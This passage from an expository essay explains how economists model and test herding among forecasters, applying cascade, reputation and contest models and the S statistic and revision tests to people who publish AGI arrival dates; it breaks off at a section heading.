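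These results show that people can form cascades, but they don't show that people usually copy too much. Georg Weizsäcker combined 13 sets of data from cascade experiments and found that participants followed the people before them far less than they should have, given the payoffs. Kwasnica and colleagues similarly found that people gave too little weight to another participant's earnings forecast, so people seem to trust themselves too much, at least in laboratories.

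### Followers who forget that others follow

Nadia knew that every yes from the fourth onward would give her successors no new information. A less careful forecaster might treat a hundred yeses as separate pieces of evidence. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, studied followers who make this mistake. These followers understand that each person before them used private evidence, but forget that those people also learned from one another.

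In the model, each person publishes an exact probability, so rational followers would eventually learn the truth. But naive followers count early evidence repeatedly. The third forecaster counts Ruth's evidence twice, once from her forecast and once from Tom's, which already includes it. The fourth counts it four times, because the third forecast includes it twice, and the tenth counts it 256 times. Tom's evidence gets half the weight of Ruth's, and each later person's gets half the weight of the previous person's.

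If the first few people get misleading evidence, later ones may never correct the error. In Eyster and Rabin's simulation, a single piece of private evidence pointed the right way about three quarters of the time. By the tenth person, naive followers gave the truth a probability of 5% or less in about 11% of runs, compared with 0.2% for rational followers. The naive followers also later became completely certain. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, repaired a gap in the proof that naive followers always end up certain.

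Rational followers rarely become this confident in a wrong answer. If two answers are equally likely at the start, a rational person can be 99% sure of the wrong one at most about 1% of the time. In the newspaper's yes-or-no cascade, 25% of cascades were wrong, but nobody in them had good reason to be very confident. So a group that is wrong and certain is better explained by naive following, or by misleading public evidence that everyone trusts too much, than by a rational cascade.

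Naive followers can still go wrong when they keep getting evidence of their own. Eyster and Rabin also considered three people who take turns forever, each receiving new private evidence every time. They can all become certain of something false by watching one another, even though each would learn the truth by ignoring the others. People who publish AGI dates are in a similar position, since they revise repeatedly and read each other between revisions.

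It is less clear how often people really do this. According to Eyster and Rabin, most experiments used designs in which naive and rational followers would act alike. One analysis that could separate several types of participant found that more of them behaved like naive followers than like any other type. Another found that long cascades were harder to break than short ones, as one would expect if people grow surer with every answer. A rational cascade would be as easy to break after a thousand answers as after three. People can make this mistake and still trust themselves too much, because the mistake is about how much weight they give early speakers compared with later ones.

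Eyster and Rabin assume that naive followers know when everyone has seen the same public evidence and don't count it again. Such followers would therefore do better with the recording of a public demonstration than with private evidence. This assumption may be too generous, because participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment often counted a shared source several times even though they knew it was shared.

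### Safer to be wrong together

The people in all these examples report what they believe, unlike the consultant who expected AGI in 2040 but published 2035. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained why someone might do this. Their model is about managers making investments, but it applies equally to forecasters.

The main assumption is that able forecasters tend to see the same thing, while less able ones see noise. If two able forecasters are both wrong, they saw the same misleading evidence. So agreement between two forecasters suggests that both are able.

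Suppose half of all consultants are able, and clients can't tell which. All able consultants receive the same evidence about whether AGI will arrive before 2035, and it is right 80% of the time. The others might as well flip coins. A rival publishes first, and then our consultant does. If the clients believe that both are reporting their own evidence honestly, this is how likely they will think it that our consultant is able once they know the outcome:

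| Outcome | Probability that the consultant is able |
|---|---|
| Both were right | 65% |
| Only the consultant was right | 53% |
| Both were wrong | 46% |
| Only the consultant was wrong | 13% |

If the consultant and his rival are both wrong, the consultant's reputation falls only slightly from the clients' initial 50%, but if he alone is wrong, it falls sharply. When his evidence contradicts the rival's, he can't tell which of them is right, so reporting honestly would leave him with an average reputation of 33%, compared with 56% if he copies the rival.

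Experienced clients will notice that consultants copy one another, and will then learn nothing from agreement. A consultant still has a reason to copy, because his reputation stays at 50% if he agrees, whereas if he openly disagrees, clients may infer that his evidence differed and lower it to 33%.

The shared evidence matters because, if able consultants made independent mistakes, the clients would judge our consultant only on whether he was right, whatever his rival had said. They would think him 62% likely to be able if he was right and 29% likely if he was wrong.

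Clients may have to wait many years to learn whether an AGI forecast was right. Until then, they can judge the consultant only by whether he agrees with other people. In the example, they rate him at 60% if he agrees and 33% if he disagrees, as long as they still trust him to be honest. If anything, this makes copying more tempting for AGI forecasters than for analysts who predict next quarter's earnings.

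### Hiding differences and exaggerating them

Reputation can also bring forecasts together when nobody has seen anyone else's new date. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) explain how in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, using Ottaviani and Sorensen's earlier models.

The three forecasters who watched Monday's recording in separate offices shared an old belief that, combined with the recording, pointed to AGI in 2035.4. The audience knows this and wants to know how good each forecaster's private evidence is. The third forecaster's evidence pointed to 2051, and her honest forecast was 2038. If she publishes 2038, the audience can infer that her evidence pointed to 2051. But she expects AGI in 2038, so she expects her evidence to eventually look about 13 years off.

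She would look better informed if the audience thought her private evidence had pointed to 2038. She has to publish 2035.8 to give that impression. The other two forecasters have the same incentive, so all three publish forecasts that are closer to the shared information than their actual estimates are.

A contest has the opposite effect. Suppose that only the most accurate forecaster gets any attention, and that forecasters with the same date have to share it. The value of naming a date then depends on

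(probability that the date is right) ÷ (share of rivals who would name it if it were right)

Dates close to what everyone knows are crowded. By moving further out, a forecaster gives up some chance of being right but shares the prize with fewer people if she is. With many rivals, the weight w that each forecaster gives her private evidence solves

h × w² + s × w − s = 0

where h is again the precision of the shared information and s that of the private evidence. With h = 0.05 and s = 0.01, w is 0.36, more than twice the honest weight of 1/6.

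| Private evidence points to | Honest forecast | To look well informed | To win a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 2036.0 | 2035.5 | 2036.7 |
| 2045 | 2037.0 | 2035.7 | 2038.8 |
| 2051 | 2038.0 | 2035.8 | 2041.0 |

All three forecasters started at 2045, so every forecast in the table is a move to an earlier date. An observer who knew only that the three had moved together could not tell whether they were being honest, hiding their differences or exaggerating them. The spread is two years for the honest forecasts, about four months for those shaded to look good, and more than four years for those in the contest. But to tell these cases apart by their spread, the observer would need to know how far apart honest forecasts should be.

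The dates in the third column would fool the audience only until it came to expect shading and stopped taking the forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sorensen show that forecasters can then credibly convey which way their private evidence points but not how strongly, so some of their information is lost. Marinovic and colleagues illustrate this with a report in *The Economist* that a group of London garbage men, who presumably had no reputation as forecasters to protect, had been surprisingly good at forecasting the economy.

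Most forecasters care about both their reputation and standing out. In Marinovic and colleagues' combined model, the balance between these motives determines whether forecasters shade their forecasts toward the consensus or exaggerate their differences from it. They forecast honestly only if the two motives cancel out exactly. Which motive is stronger is an empirical question, and some studies of analysts' forecast errors have found exaggeration.

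### Do careers reward agreement?

If reputation makes forecasters conform, those with the most to lose should conform most. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, tested this by comparing analysts' earnings forecasts with what happened to their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus, even when the analysts compared were equally accurate.

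Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones, and tended to publish later and revise more often. Fear of standing out could explain this behavior, but novices may also know less, in which case they should wait for better-informed colleagues and rely on their forecasts. The penalty for boldness shows that analysts had a reason to hide their views, but not that they did so.

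Career incentives can also push analysts away from the consensus. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage house. After allowing for accuracy, so were analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus. Among analysts covering stocks that their own employer was helping to sell, job moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. An analyst in that position may do better by standing out in the direction the employer likes.

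Evidence on economists points to reputation more clearly. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont tracked economists' forecasts in a *Business Week* survey over their careers. As the economists became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and significantly less accurate. If young economists stayed near the consensus only because they knew less, older ones should have become more accurate as they moved away from it. Lamont concluded that reputation affected their forecasts.

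The older economists might have been more honest, or they might have been exaggerating to get attention. Their worse accuracy doesn't show which, because a forecast close to the consensus incorporates other forecasters' information. A young economist who hides her real view may therefore be more accurate than one who reveals hers. The older economists may also have been using outdated methods, without considering their reputations.

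*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test with the Philadelphia Fed's survey and got results that contradicted his. The paper's explanation was that the Philadelphia survey does not reveal who made which forecast, while *Business Week* printed names. If anonymity explains the difference, the two results together support the reputational theory, because economists can't build a reputation on forecasts that nobody can trace to them. But the two surveys could differ in many other ways, including who takes part.

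None of these studies looked at the days after a major public event, when the forecast that avoids standing out can change quickly. If most forecasters take until Friday to respond to Monday's news by moving from 2036 to 2033, anyone who moves on Monday night stands out, and so does anyone still at 2036 on Friday. Fear of standing out could therefore make forecasters wait briefly and then revise in a rush.

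### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most in what would happen if forecasters could not see one another's new dates. Hiding the dates would prevent a cascade and stop the consultant from copying his rival, but forecasters could still shade their forecasts towards information that everyone already has, because they can do that alone. Removing that incentive would require hiding the forecasters' names from the audience. In the table, bias means the difference between what a forecaster reports and what she believes.

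| Explanation | Order of movement | Use of private information | Bias in the reported forecast | If others' new forecasts are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common information shock | No leaders needed; people move when they have studied the news | Each person gives it due weight | None | Revisions stay the same |
| Information cascade | Early movers, then followers | Early movers use it; followers ignore it | None, although the belief may rest on very little evidence | No cascade; answers vary with private evidence |
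| Naive following | Early movers, then followers who grow too sure | Early movers' evidence swamps everyone else's | None, but the belief itself is overconfident | Double-counting stops |
| Copying a rival to protect a reputation | A leader, then followers | Followers leave it out of their reports | Towards the leader's forecast | Copying stops |
| Shading to look well informed | Can happen all at once | Forecasters understate it | Towards what everyone already knows | Shading continues |
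| Contest for attention | Can happen all at once | Forecasters overstate it | Away from what everyone already knows | Exaggeration continues |

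## Can forecast errors reveal herding when everyone shares the news?

Forecast errors can reveal some kinds of herding, because people who shade their forecasts towards the consensus miss in a predictable direction. If the consensus is 2033, the consultant who expects AGI in 2040 but publishes 2035 has moved his forecast towards it. If his real estimate has a standard deviation of ten years, he believes there is only a 31% chance that AGI will arrive before 2035. If he shades all his forecasts like this, and his private estimates are sound, those above the consensus will turn out too high much less than half the time.

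### The S statistic

In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) built a test on this idea for analysts who forecast company earnings. In their sense, a forecast is honest if the analyst thinks earnings are equally likely to fall above or below it. If her beliefs are sound, half of her honest forecasts will be too high and half too low.

The same must hold separately for her forecasts above the consensus and for those below it, because she could see the consensus when she reported. If her forecasts above the consensus overshot 60% of the time, she could have improved them by lowering them a little.

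Someone who herds pulls her high forecasts down and her low forecasts up. Her forecasts above the consensus then overshoot less than half the time, and those below it undershoot less than half the time. Someone who anti-herds pushes her forecasts outwards, and both shares rise above half. The test statistic, S, is the average of the two:

S = ½ × (share of forecasts above the consensus that overshoot the outcome + share of forecasts below the consensus that undershoot it)

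Honest forecasts give an S of 0.5. A lower figure indicates herding and a higher one anti-herding.

Suppose a group of analysts has made 400 forecasts, half of them above the consensus at the time and half below. Of the 200 above, 120 overshot, which is 0.60. Of the 200 below, 110 undershot, which is 0.55. S is therefore 0.575. If the analysts were honest and their errors independent, the standard error of S would be

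¼ × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.025

so S is three standard errors above 0.5. Honest analysts would end up that far from 0.5, in either direction, only about once in 370 tries. These analysts probably exaggerated their differences from the consensus.

Given enough outcomes, S can also show whether the three forecasters in separate offices were honest, hid their differences or exaggerated them, even if nobody knows how wide an honest spread would be. Suppose the week were repeated thousands of times, and the consensus were the date that the public evidence pointed to. Honest forecasts would give an S of 0.50, even though their errors are correlated at 0.83. Hiding differences to look well informed would give 0.39, and exaggerating them to win the contest would give 0.65.

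### Why a common shock cancels

Suppose a company wins a huge order that no analyst foresaw, and its earnings come in far above the consensus. Even most of the forecasts above the consensus turn out too low. Perhaps only 30% of them overshoot, while 70% of the forecasts below the consensus undershoot. The average of the two shares is still 0.5, so a shared surprise alone does not make honest analysts look like a herd. Common noise and shared optimism cancel in the same way, because anything that moves every forecast up or down relative to the outcome raises one share and lowers the other.

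This happened in Germany in 1998, when 83% of analysts' earnings forecasts were too high. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, found that 86.0% of the forecasts above the consensus were too high that year, but only 18.5% of those below it were too low. S was 0.523, slightly on the side of anti-herding, even though the errors alone would have looked like herding.

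The cancellation is exact only if the forecasters are honest. If they are herding, a large shock moves S closer to 0.5 and partly hides the herding. For example, if herding makes both shares 0.40 in a calm year, a shock as large as the forecasters' typical error would change them to about 0.77 and 0.11, raising S from 0.40 to 0.44. A large shock also moves S towards 0.5 when forecasters are anti-herding, so the low figure for 1998 doesn't show that German analysts exaggerated less that year.

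If every forecast misses on the same side, S will be 0.5 whether or not the forecasters herded. For example, if AGI arrives later than all twenty forecasters said, none of the forecasts above their consensus will have overshot and all of those below it will have undershot. The test needs many outcomes, so economists have mostly used it on quantities such as earnings and exchange rates, where new results keep arriving.

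### Earnings analysts seem to exaggerate

When Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to US analysts, they found the opposite of herding: the analysts' forecasts went too far from the consensus, in the direction of their private information. Naujoks and colleagues report that the US data ran from 1989 to 2001. They repeated the test on 77,279 German forecasts from 1994 to 2005, comparing each forecast with the average of other analysts' latest forecasts from the previous 90 days. They left out any published on the same day, which the analyst might not have seen.

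In Germany, 61.7% of the forecasts above the consensus overshot and 54.9% of those below it undershot, giving an S of 0.583. With so many forecasts, the 95% confidence interval ran only from 0.579 to 0.586. S was above 0.5 in all twelve years, and it was almost the same when Naujoks and colleagues counted only revisions of earlier forecasts.

They describe the result as analysts biasing their forecasts away from the consensus 58.3% of the time, which is misleading because honest analysts would score 50%. An S of 0.583 could come from a small exaggeration in most forecasts or a large one in a few. Some analysts could even be herding, if others exaggerate enough to outweigh them.

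The German data also include the technology companies of the Neuer Markt, a section of the Frankfurt stock exchange for young firms, during the "new economy" bubble. S showed significant anti-herding there too, contrary to the popular opinion that analysts had simply followed one another. Analysts may well have shared a wildly optimistic view of these companies, but shared optimism cancels out of S. The result therefore shows only that they did not also bias their forecasts towards one another's.

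Eric Zitzewitz had reached a similar conclusion in 2001 by a different method, a regression on US earnings forecasts from 1993 to 1999. He estimated that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4. An analyst whose honest forecast was 2 cents above the consensus would typically publish one almost 5 cents above it. The factor in the earlier contest example was a little over 2.

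Exchange-rate forecasters seem to exaggerate as well. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *A Note on Forecasting Emerging Market Exchange Rates*, ran the test on 4,765 forecasts of 18 currencies and got an S of 0.676. Every currency was above 0.5, from 0.596 for the Chilean peso to 0.761 for the Indian rupee. They measured the consensus as the average forecast in the same survey, which the forecasters could not have seen before answering. But they got very similar results when they replaced it with the current exchange rate or the forward rate, which the forecasters did know.

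A larger and more recent study had less clear-cut results. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt used forecasts of nine major currencies up to 2024 and a regression version of the same idea to test whether a forecaster's errors depend on how far her forecast was from the consensus. They ran the regression separately for each forecaster and found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, anti-herding in about 31% and herding in about 18%. Their results suggest that forecasters differ, which a single S for a whole group cannot show.

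Factors other than exaggeration can also push S above 0.5. Idiosyncratic noise raises S because a random error moves a forecast away from both the consensus and the outcome. Companies also raise it when they adjust their accounts to match what analysts expect. This pulls the outcome towards the consensus, so forecasts above the consensus overshoot more often and those below it undershoot more often.

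### Incentives or overconfidence?

An analyst may give her own evidence too much weight to attract attention or because she overestimates its quality. Either produces an S above 0.5. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, tried to distinguish the two explanations using about 1.37 million US earnings forecasts by 5,306 analysts.

They first calculated the share of forecasts that were either above both the consensus and the outcome or below both. This share was 0.506 overall, 0.674 for forecasts above the consensus and 0.412 for those below it. S weights the two groups equally, so it would be 0.543. The overall share is lower because nearly two thirds of the forecasts were below the consensus.

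Shared optimism would produce a gap like the one between 0.674 and 0.412, but Chen and Jiang argue that it can't fully explain the gap. If analysts had added the same few cents to every forecast, their errors would not have depended on their distance from the consensus. Instead, forecasts above the consensus overshot by another 0.75 cents, on average, for each extra cent of distance. Forecasts below the consensus were too high by another 0.14 cents for each extra cent, so analysts with bad news had not gone low enough. Chen and Jiang concluded that analysts exaggerated good news and played down bad news.

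To find out why, they needed a measure of ability that exaggeration could not affect. They measured how often an analyst's forecasts fell on the same side of the consensus as actual earnings. If an analyst expects earnings to beat the consensus by 2 cents but publishes a forecast 5 cents above it, the forecast is still on the same side as an honest one would be.

Chen and Jiang reasoned that overconfidence grows when people credit themselves for past successes, so it should depend on an analyst's record and not on her real ability. Analysts who exaggerate deliberately, by contrast, know how good they are, and the weaker ones have less of a future in the profession to risk. Chen and Jiang found that among analysts with similar records, the less able exaggerated more. Analysts also exaggerated good news more for heavily traded stocks, where a bold forecast can earn their employer more in commissions.

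Chen and Jiang found that abler analysts were further from the consensus, which suggests that analysts know something about their own ability. This counts against one objection to the result on ability. If analysts had no idea how good they were and all gave their own evidence the same weight, that weight would be most excessive for the least able, who would seem to exaggerate most without meaning to. But abler analysts would then be closer to the consensus, because their evidence is less noisy.

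Other evidence in the paper is weaker. Analysts exaggerated good news more when their employer went on to help the company sell securities. They may have been courting the company's business, but Chen and Jiang acknowledge that sincere enthusiasm might have won it. Chen and Jiang also report that exaggeration faded as the earnings announcement approached, when errors are more likely to be remembered. Two years ahead, about 80% of forecasts above the consensus overshot actual earnings and about 25% of those below it undershot them. A month ahead, both figures were about 50%. But the average of the two fell only from about 53% to 50%, so most of this pattern could be shared optimism wearing off.

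On the whole, the paper makes a reasonable case that incentives matter more than overconfidence, although some analysts may well be overconfident too.

### Distance from the consensus is a poor guide

Chen and Jiang also show why researchers should not measure herding by how close a forecast is to the consensus. Closeness depends on both the quality of an analyst's evidence and how honestly she uses it.

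Suppose Priya's evidence is as good as the consensus, so she rightly gives it a weight of one half. Mark's evidence deserves a weight of only one tenth, but he gives it one fifth. Mark exaggerates by a factor of two, yet his forecasts will typically be about 11% closer to the consensus than Priya's, so a researcher who measured boldness by distance from the consensus would call Priya bolder.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon's finding that inexperienced analysts' forecasts were close to the consensus is therefore weak evidence of herding. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007) point out in *Do Analysts Herd?* that Zitzewitz allowed for the quality of analysts' information and found that the less experienced ones exaggerated their differences.

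### Recommendations point the other way

Analysts also advise investors to buy, hold or sell stocks, and studies of this advice have found herding.

*Herding among security analysts* (Welch, 2000) found that one analyst's recommendations had a significant positive influence on the next two analysts' recommendations. Welch traced this to short-lived information in the latest revisions, so the later analysts may have been learning from the earlier ones or reacting to the same news. He could not tell which, because he had no record of what information each analyst received.

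The prevailing consensus also influenced analysts. If they move towards it because it reflects good information, it should influence them more when it turns out to be right about the stock price. Welch found that it did not, and took this as a sign that analysts were following the consensus on the basis of little information, as they would in a cascade.

But misleading news that reaches everyone could produce the same pattern. Some analysts will respond on Monday and form the consensus, and others will respond on Thursday and appear to follow it. The consensus will turn out to be wrong, and its apparent influence will be just as strong as when the news was accurate. Welch's result makes it less likely that analysts followed the consensus because it was well informed, but it doesn't show that they were copying it.

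Jegadeesh and Kim tested for herding using investors' reactions instead. If analysts dislike standing out, one who moves away from the consensus must have strong evidence, while one who moves towards it may have very little. Investors who understand this will react more to moves away from the consensus. If analysts like standing out, investors will react more to moves towards it. If analysts don't care either way, the direction of the move should make no difference.

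Jegadeesh and Kim studied 49,255 recommendations that US analysts raised or lowered by one step on a five-point scale, from strong sell to strong buy. On the day of the change, the stock moved about 2% on average in the direction of the new advice. It moved another 0.75 percentage points for each step that the new recommendation was beyond the consensus in that direction. For example, an upgrade from hold to buy would raise the price by 1.5 percentage points more if the other analysts all said hold than if they all said strong buy. This effect was more than twice as strong for downgrades as for upgrades, as one might expect if analysts especially dislike being the only ones to give bad news.

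Jegadeesh summed it up in EmoryBusiness' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011): "The market is smart enough not to blindly follow analysts."

Common news seems unlikely to explain the result. The effect was about the same when Jegadeesh and Kim left out changes within three days of an earnings announcement, and when they kept only changes made at least five days after another analyst's. But a slow analyst could also produce it. If she upgrades a stock in March because of something her colleagues noticed in January, she moves towards the consensus without any wish to conform. Investors learn nothing new, so the price would barely move. The five-day check would not exclude her upgrade, because she was two months late.

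The test shows that investors treat agreement among analysts as less informative than disagreement, which is good evidence of herding only if investors know why analysts agree.

### How much do the different data explain?

The two sets of results could both be true, because forecasting earnings and recommending stocks reward different behavior. A company announces its earnings on a known date, and anyone can then see whose forecast was closest. A "buy" recommendation has no such date, and it may itself move the price used to judge it. Chen and Jiang suggest that analysts are more disciplined when their accuracy is easier to measure. Analysts have more reason to stay with the crowd when nobody can score their advice, because they can't win by being exactly right.

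Recommendations are also coarser than forecasts. An analyst who is slightly more optimistic than her colleagues can add a cent to her earnings forecast, but she has to raise her recommendation a whole step or leave it unchanged. Cascades form more easily when people have only a few options to choose from, so some of the herding in recommendations may consist of cascades.

Forecasts of AGI dates are as fine-grained as earnings forecasts, but for now they are as hard to score as recommendations. We therefore can't safely assume that AGI forecasters exaggerate just because earnings analysts do.

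Even among studies of earnings forecasts, the results conflict. Several early studies found herding, which Jegadeesh and Kim attribute to methods that did not properly allow for analysts having similar information. That explanation works less well for *Do Financial Analysts Herd?*, which used mergers between brokerage houses and found strong evidence of an incentive to herd. When two brokerages merge, fewer analysts follow a company, usually for reasons unrelated to that company. In the study's theory, a fall in the number of forecasters makes forecasts more spread out if the forecasters want to match one another, and less spread out if they want to differ.

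The merger study and the S statistic measure different things, so their results do not directly contradict each other. An analyst might want to match her colleagues but overrate her own evidence so much that her forecasts are still too far from theirs. S would then be above 0.5 despite her incentive to herd. The type of data and the choice of test each explain some of the disagreement.

### A rational cascade passes the test

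S can detect copying only when a forecast departs from the best estimate the forecaster could have made. This is its most important limit for interpreting a joint shift, because someone who copies for good reasons publishes exactly that estimate. Allayioti and Garratt explain that the private estimate the test uses as its standard already draws on other analysts' published forecasts, public news and the analyst's own research.

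In Anna's case, only she had seen the recording, and the three forecasters worked from her date. If this happened thousands of times, their forecasts would overshoot half the time, whether they were above or below hers, and S would be 0.5. S would also be 0.5 if all three had watched the recording themselves, so it cannot be used to tell whether they relied on Anna.

The same is true of cascades. Suppose one analyst investigates a company and ten others, who know nothing about it, sensibly adopt her estimate and adjust it slightly for whatever they hear. If she is wrong, all eleven will be wrong in the same direction, but her mistake cancels out of the test like any other common shock. Any analyst who repeats her figure exactly drops out of the calculation, because his forecast is neither above nor below the consensus. The eleven forecasts could rest almost entirely on one person's work and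 still give an S of 0.5.

But honest mistakes can look like herding. A forecaster who trusts her colleagues too much, without any wish to please them, will stay too close to the consensus and have an S below 0.5. Naujoks and colleagues warn that forecasters who adjust too slowly from the last reported figure can produce the same result. They checked for this in the German data and found little sign of it.

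So if the twenty AGI forecasters had a long record on other questions with an S of 0.5, we would have some reason to think they usually publish what they believe. But we still would not know how many formed those beliefs by studying the recording and how many by reading one another.

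## Does moving towards the consensus prove herding?

People who copy others should move towards them, so economists also look for herding in the direction of each revision. They check whether forecasters who stood above the consensus tend to come down and those below it tend to go up. The usual test fits a line to

revision = a + b × (previous forecast − consensus)

Here a is the shift everyone makes, and b measures how a forecaster's distance from the consensus affects her revision. If b is −0.3, someone ten years above the consensus tends to move three years towards it, on top of the general shift. Researchers read a negative b as herding and a positive b as anti-herding. Unlike S, this test doesn't require known outcomes, so researchers could run it on AGI forecasts today.

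But b can be negative even when no forecaster has copied another. The two forecasters who started from 2060 and 2040 each watched Monday's recording alone. Their initial consensus was 2050. The forecaster ten years above it moved 21.6 years earlier, and the one ten years below it moved 5.6 years earlier. A line through these two points has a b of −0.8, which looks like very strong herding even though each forecaster responded only to the recording.

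Economists usually follow the same forecasters across many surveys instead of comparing them in a single week. This avoids some false findings of herding, but not all.

### Growth forecasts in three countries

The revision test adapts a regression from Gallo, Granger and Jeon's *Copycats and Common Swings* (2002). They studied monthly forecasts of economic growth in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan for 1993 to 1996. Banks and research firms forecast each year's growth up to 24 times, starting in January of the year before. Gallo and colleagues estimated how much each new forecast depended on the forecaster's own previous forecast and the group's previous average, while allowing for the spread of the group's forecasts.

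In the UK, 19 of the 31 forecasters gave the group average a significant positive weight. One of them put a weight of 0.55 on its own last forecast and 0.44 on the average, so it seemed to move nearly halfway to the group each month. For every UK forecaster, the two weights summed to between 0.90 and 1.09. When they sum to exactly one, this regression becomes the revision test, and b equals minus the weight on the average.

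American forecasters gave a weight of 0.85 to their own last forecast and 0.04 to the average forecast. If the average rose by one percentage point, a forecaster's next figure would rise by only 0.04 points. The effect was statistically significant, but Gallo and colleagues overstate it when they call imitation in the United States "quite strong".

Gallo and colleagues did not count a shrinking gap between a firm's forecast and the group average as imitation unless the average also affected the firm's forecasts. The gap can shrink without the firm copying anyone. For example, a firm might forecast high growth and keep that forecast while the others gradually raise theirs.

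The group average often jumped in January. Gallo and colleagues suggest this was because new figures for the previous year had just come out, but they admit that it is difficult to tell how much of a new forecast reflects new information and how much reflects imitation. Their regression has no measure of each month's news, so a forecaster who took a month longer than her colleagues to study new figures would seem to follow their average, even if she had never looked at it.

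### Bold forecasts and herding forecasts

In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) used a simpler method to sort analysts' earnings forecasts into "bold" and "herding". Klement explains in *Catching up with contrarians* that a forecast is bold if it is above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. Any other forecast counts as herding.

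Forecasters who react identically to the same news can be put into different categories. Suppose the old consensus was 2036, and all twenty AGI forecasters watch the recording alone and move their dates three years earlier. A forecaster who had said 2040 now says 2037, which is between her old date and the consensus, so her forecast counts as herding. Another who had said 2034 now says 2031, which is earlier than both his old date and the consensus, so his forecast counts as bold.

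The method can also wrongly classify copying as boldness. If a forecaster who had predicted 2036 copies a colleague's new date of 2030, her new forecast is earlier than both her old one and the old consensus.

Clement and Tse found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had more experience, a better record or a larger employer, and less likely if they covered many industries. The bolder analysts may have had more secure careers or better evidence. The "bold" and "herding" categories can't distinguish between these explanations because they describe only where a forecast landed.

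### A slip that looks like herding

Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, asked what these tests would find if nobody herded. In his model, growth depends partly on the previous quarter's growth and partly on new developments. Each forecaster knows the previous quarter's figure, has some private evidence about the next one, and ignores the other forecasters.

He then added noise, meaning differences between forecasts that don't make them more accurate. Suppose an economist called Elena expects growth of 2.0%, as everyone else does, but publishes 2.5% because of a random slip. By the next quarter the slip has vanished and nothing else has changed, so she publishes 2.0%, lowering her forecast by the full 0.5 points it was above the consensus. If all the differences between forecasters were slips like this, b would be −1, and it would look as if everyone moved all the way to the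 consensus every quarter.

Noise includes more than careless mistakes. Forecasters may use different statistical models or have different views about normal growth. Some may aim high on purpose because they would rather be too high than too low. Clements treats all of these as noise because they move a forecast without improving it. But these differences will look like herding in the revision test only if they fade. An economist who is always half a point too high never moves towards the consensus.

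Slow or imperfect information can have a similar effect. Some economists may study the data only now and then. When they do, their forecasts move towards those of colleagues who read the same figures earlier, so they seem to be following those colleagues.

In another version of the model, forecasters never learn the true state of the economy and have only their own imperfect readings of it. The average forecast contains useful information because it combines many readings. Forecasters who ignore it make errors that it could have helped them avoid, and as new readings correct those errors, their forecasts tend to move towards the average. The revision test classifies this movement as herding, even though it occurs because the forecasters did not use each other's forecasts.

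### A consensus nobody could see

The result also depends on which consensus researchers use. Suppose three economists forecast growth in January. Private evidence leads one to forecast 2.6% and another 1.4%, while the third forecasts 2.0%. Their average is 2.0%, but none of them can see it until the survey comes out. By April, the government has published the figures that their private evidence was about. That evidence is now obsolete, and all three forecast 2.3%.

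| January forecast | Distance from January consensus | Revision in April |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| 2.0% | 0 | +0.3 |
| 1.4% | −0.6 | +0.9 |

Here b is exactly −1, although all three relied on the official figures and not on each other. Clements shows that his model always gives −1 when researchers use the current consensus, which is the average of forecasts made at the same time as the forecaster's earlier one. This happens even without noise. If a forecaster's private evidence reflects something real, her colleagues' evidence tends to reflect it too, and the consensus moves with her. Her distance from the current consensus therefore consists only of her own errors, which disappear when better figures arrive.

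Clements prefers the lagged consensus, from the previous survey, which the forecaster could have seen before she made her earlier forecast. Suppose that consensus was 2.0%. Her private evidence points to 2.8%, but such evidence is right only half the time, and otherwise growth is 2.0%. She sensibly forecasts 2.4%. When the official figures arrive, she is as likely to move up by 0.4 points as down by 0.4 points. Her distance from the lagged consensus does not predict which way she will move, so b is correctly zero.

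But the lagged consensus may miss the most obvious kind of copying. An economist might see the January survey, realize that she is an outlier and move towards the others in April. The lagged consensus comes from the survey before January's, so it may not show what she was following. Clements also notes that professional forecasters may have a good idea of what their colleagues think before a survey is published.

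### Opposite verdicts on the same forecasters

The lagged consensus prevents false alarms from sensible use of private evidence, but slips still cause them. In Clements's basic model,

b = −(variance of the noise ÷ variance of the distance from the lagged consensus)

If forecasts typically differ from the lagged consensus by one percentage point and the noise is half a point, b is −0.25. Forecasters who ignore one another then appear to move 25% of the way to the consensus each quarter.

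Tests based on forecast errors lead to the opposite conclusion, because slips like Elena's raise S. In the regression version that Clements used, the slope for the same forecasts would also be −0.25, but a negative slope in that test indicates anti-herding.

Noise is an obvious possible explanation when the same people seem to herd by one test and anti-herd by the other, but deliberate exaggeration produces the same pattern. Suppose the lagged consensus is 2.0% and an economist's honest forecast is 2.4%, but she publishes 2.8% to get attention. If her honest forecast is right on average, she will typically revise down to 2.4% after the next official figures. The revision test would classify this move towards the consensus as herding, while her errors would correctly show that she exaggerated.

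Now suppose she publishes 2.2% because she is afraid to stand out. When the official figures come out, she will typically revise up to 2.4%, away from the old consensus, which the revision test will count as anti-herding. The test therefore gives the opposite of the right answer for forecasters who shade their forecasts in this way.

In Clements's model, noise can come from forecasters giving private evidence the wrong weight. The model therefore explains why the two tests disagree, but the disagreement can't show whether forecasters made random errors or exaggerated on purpose.

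### What the US surveys show

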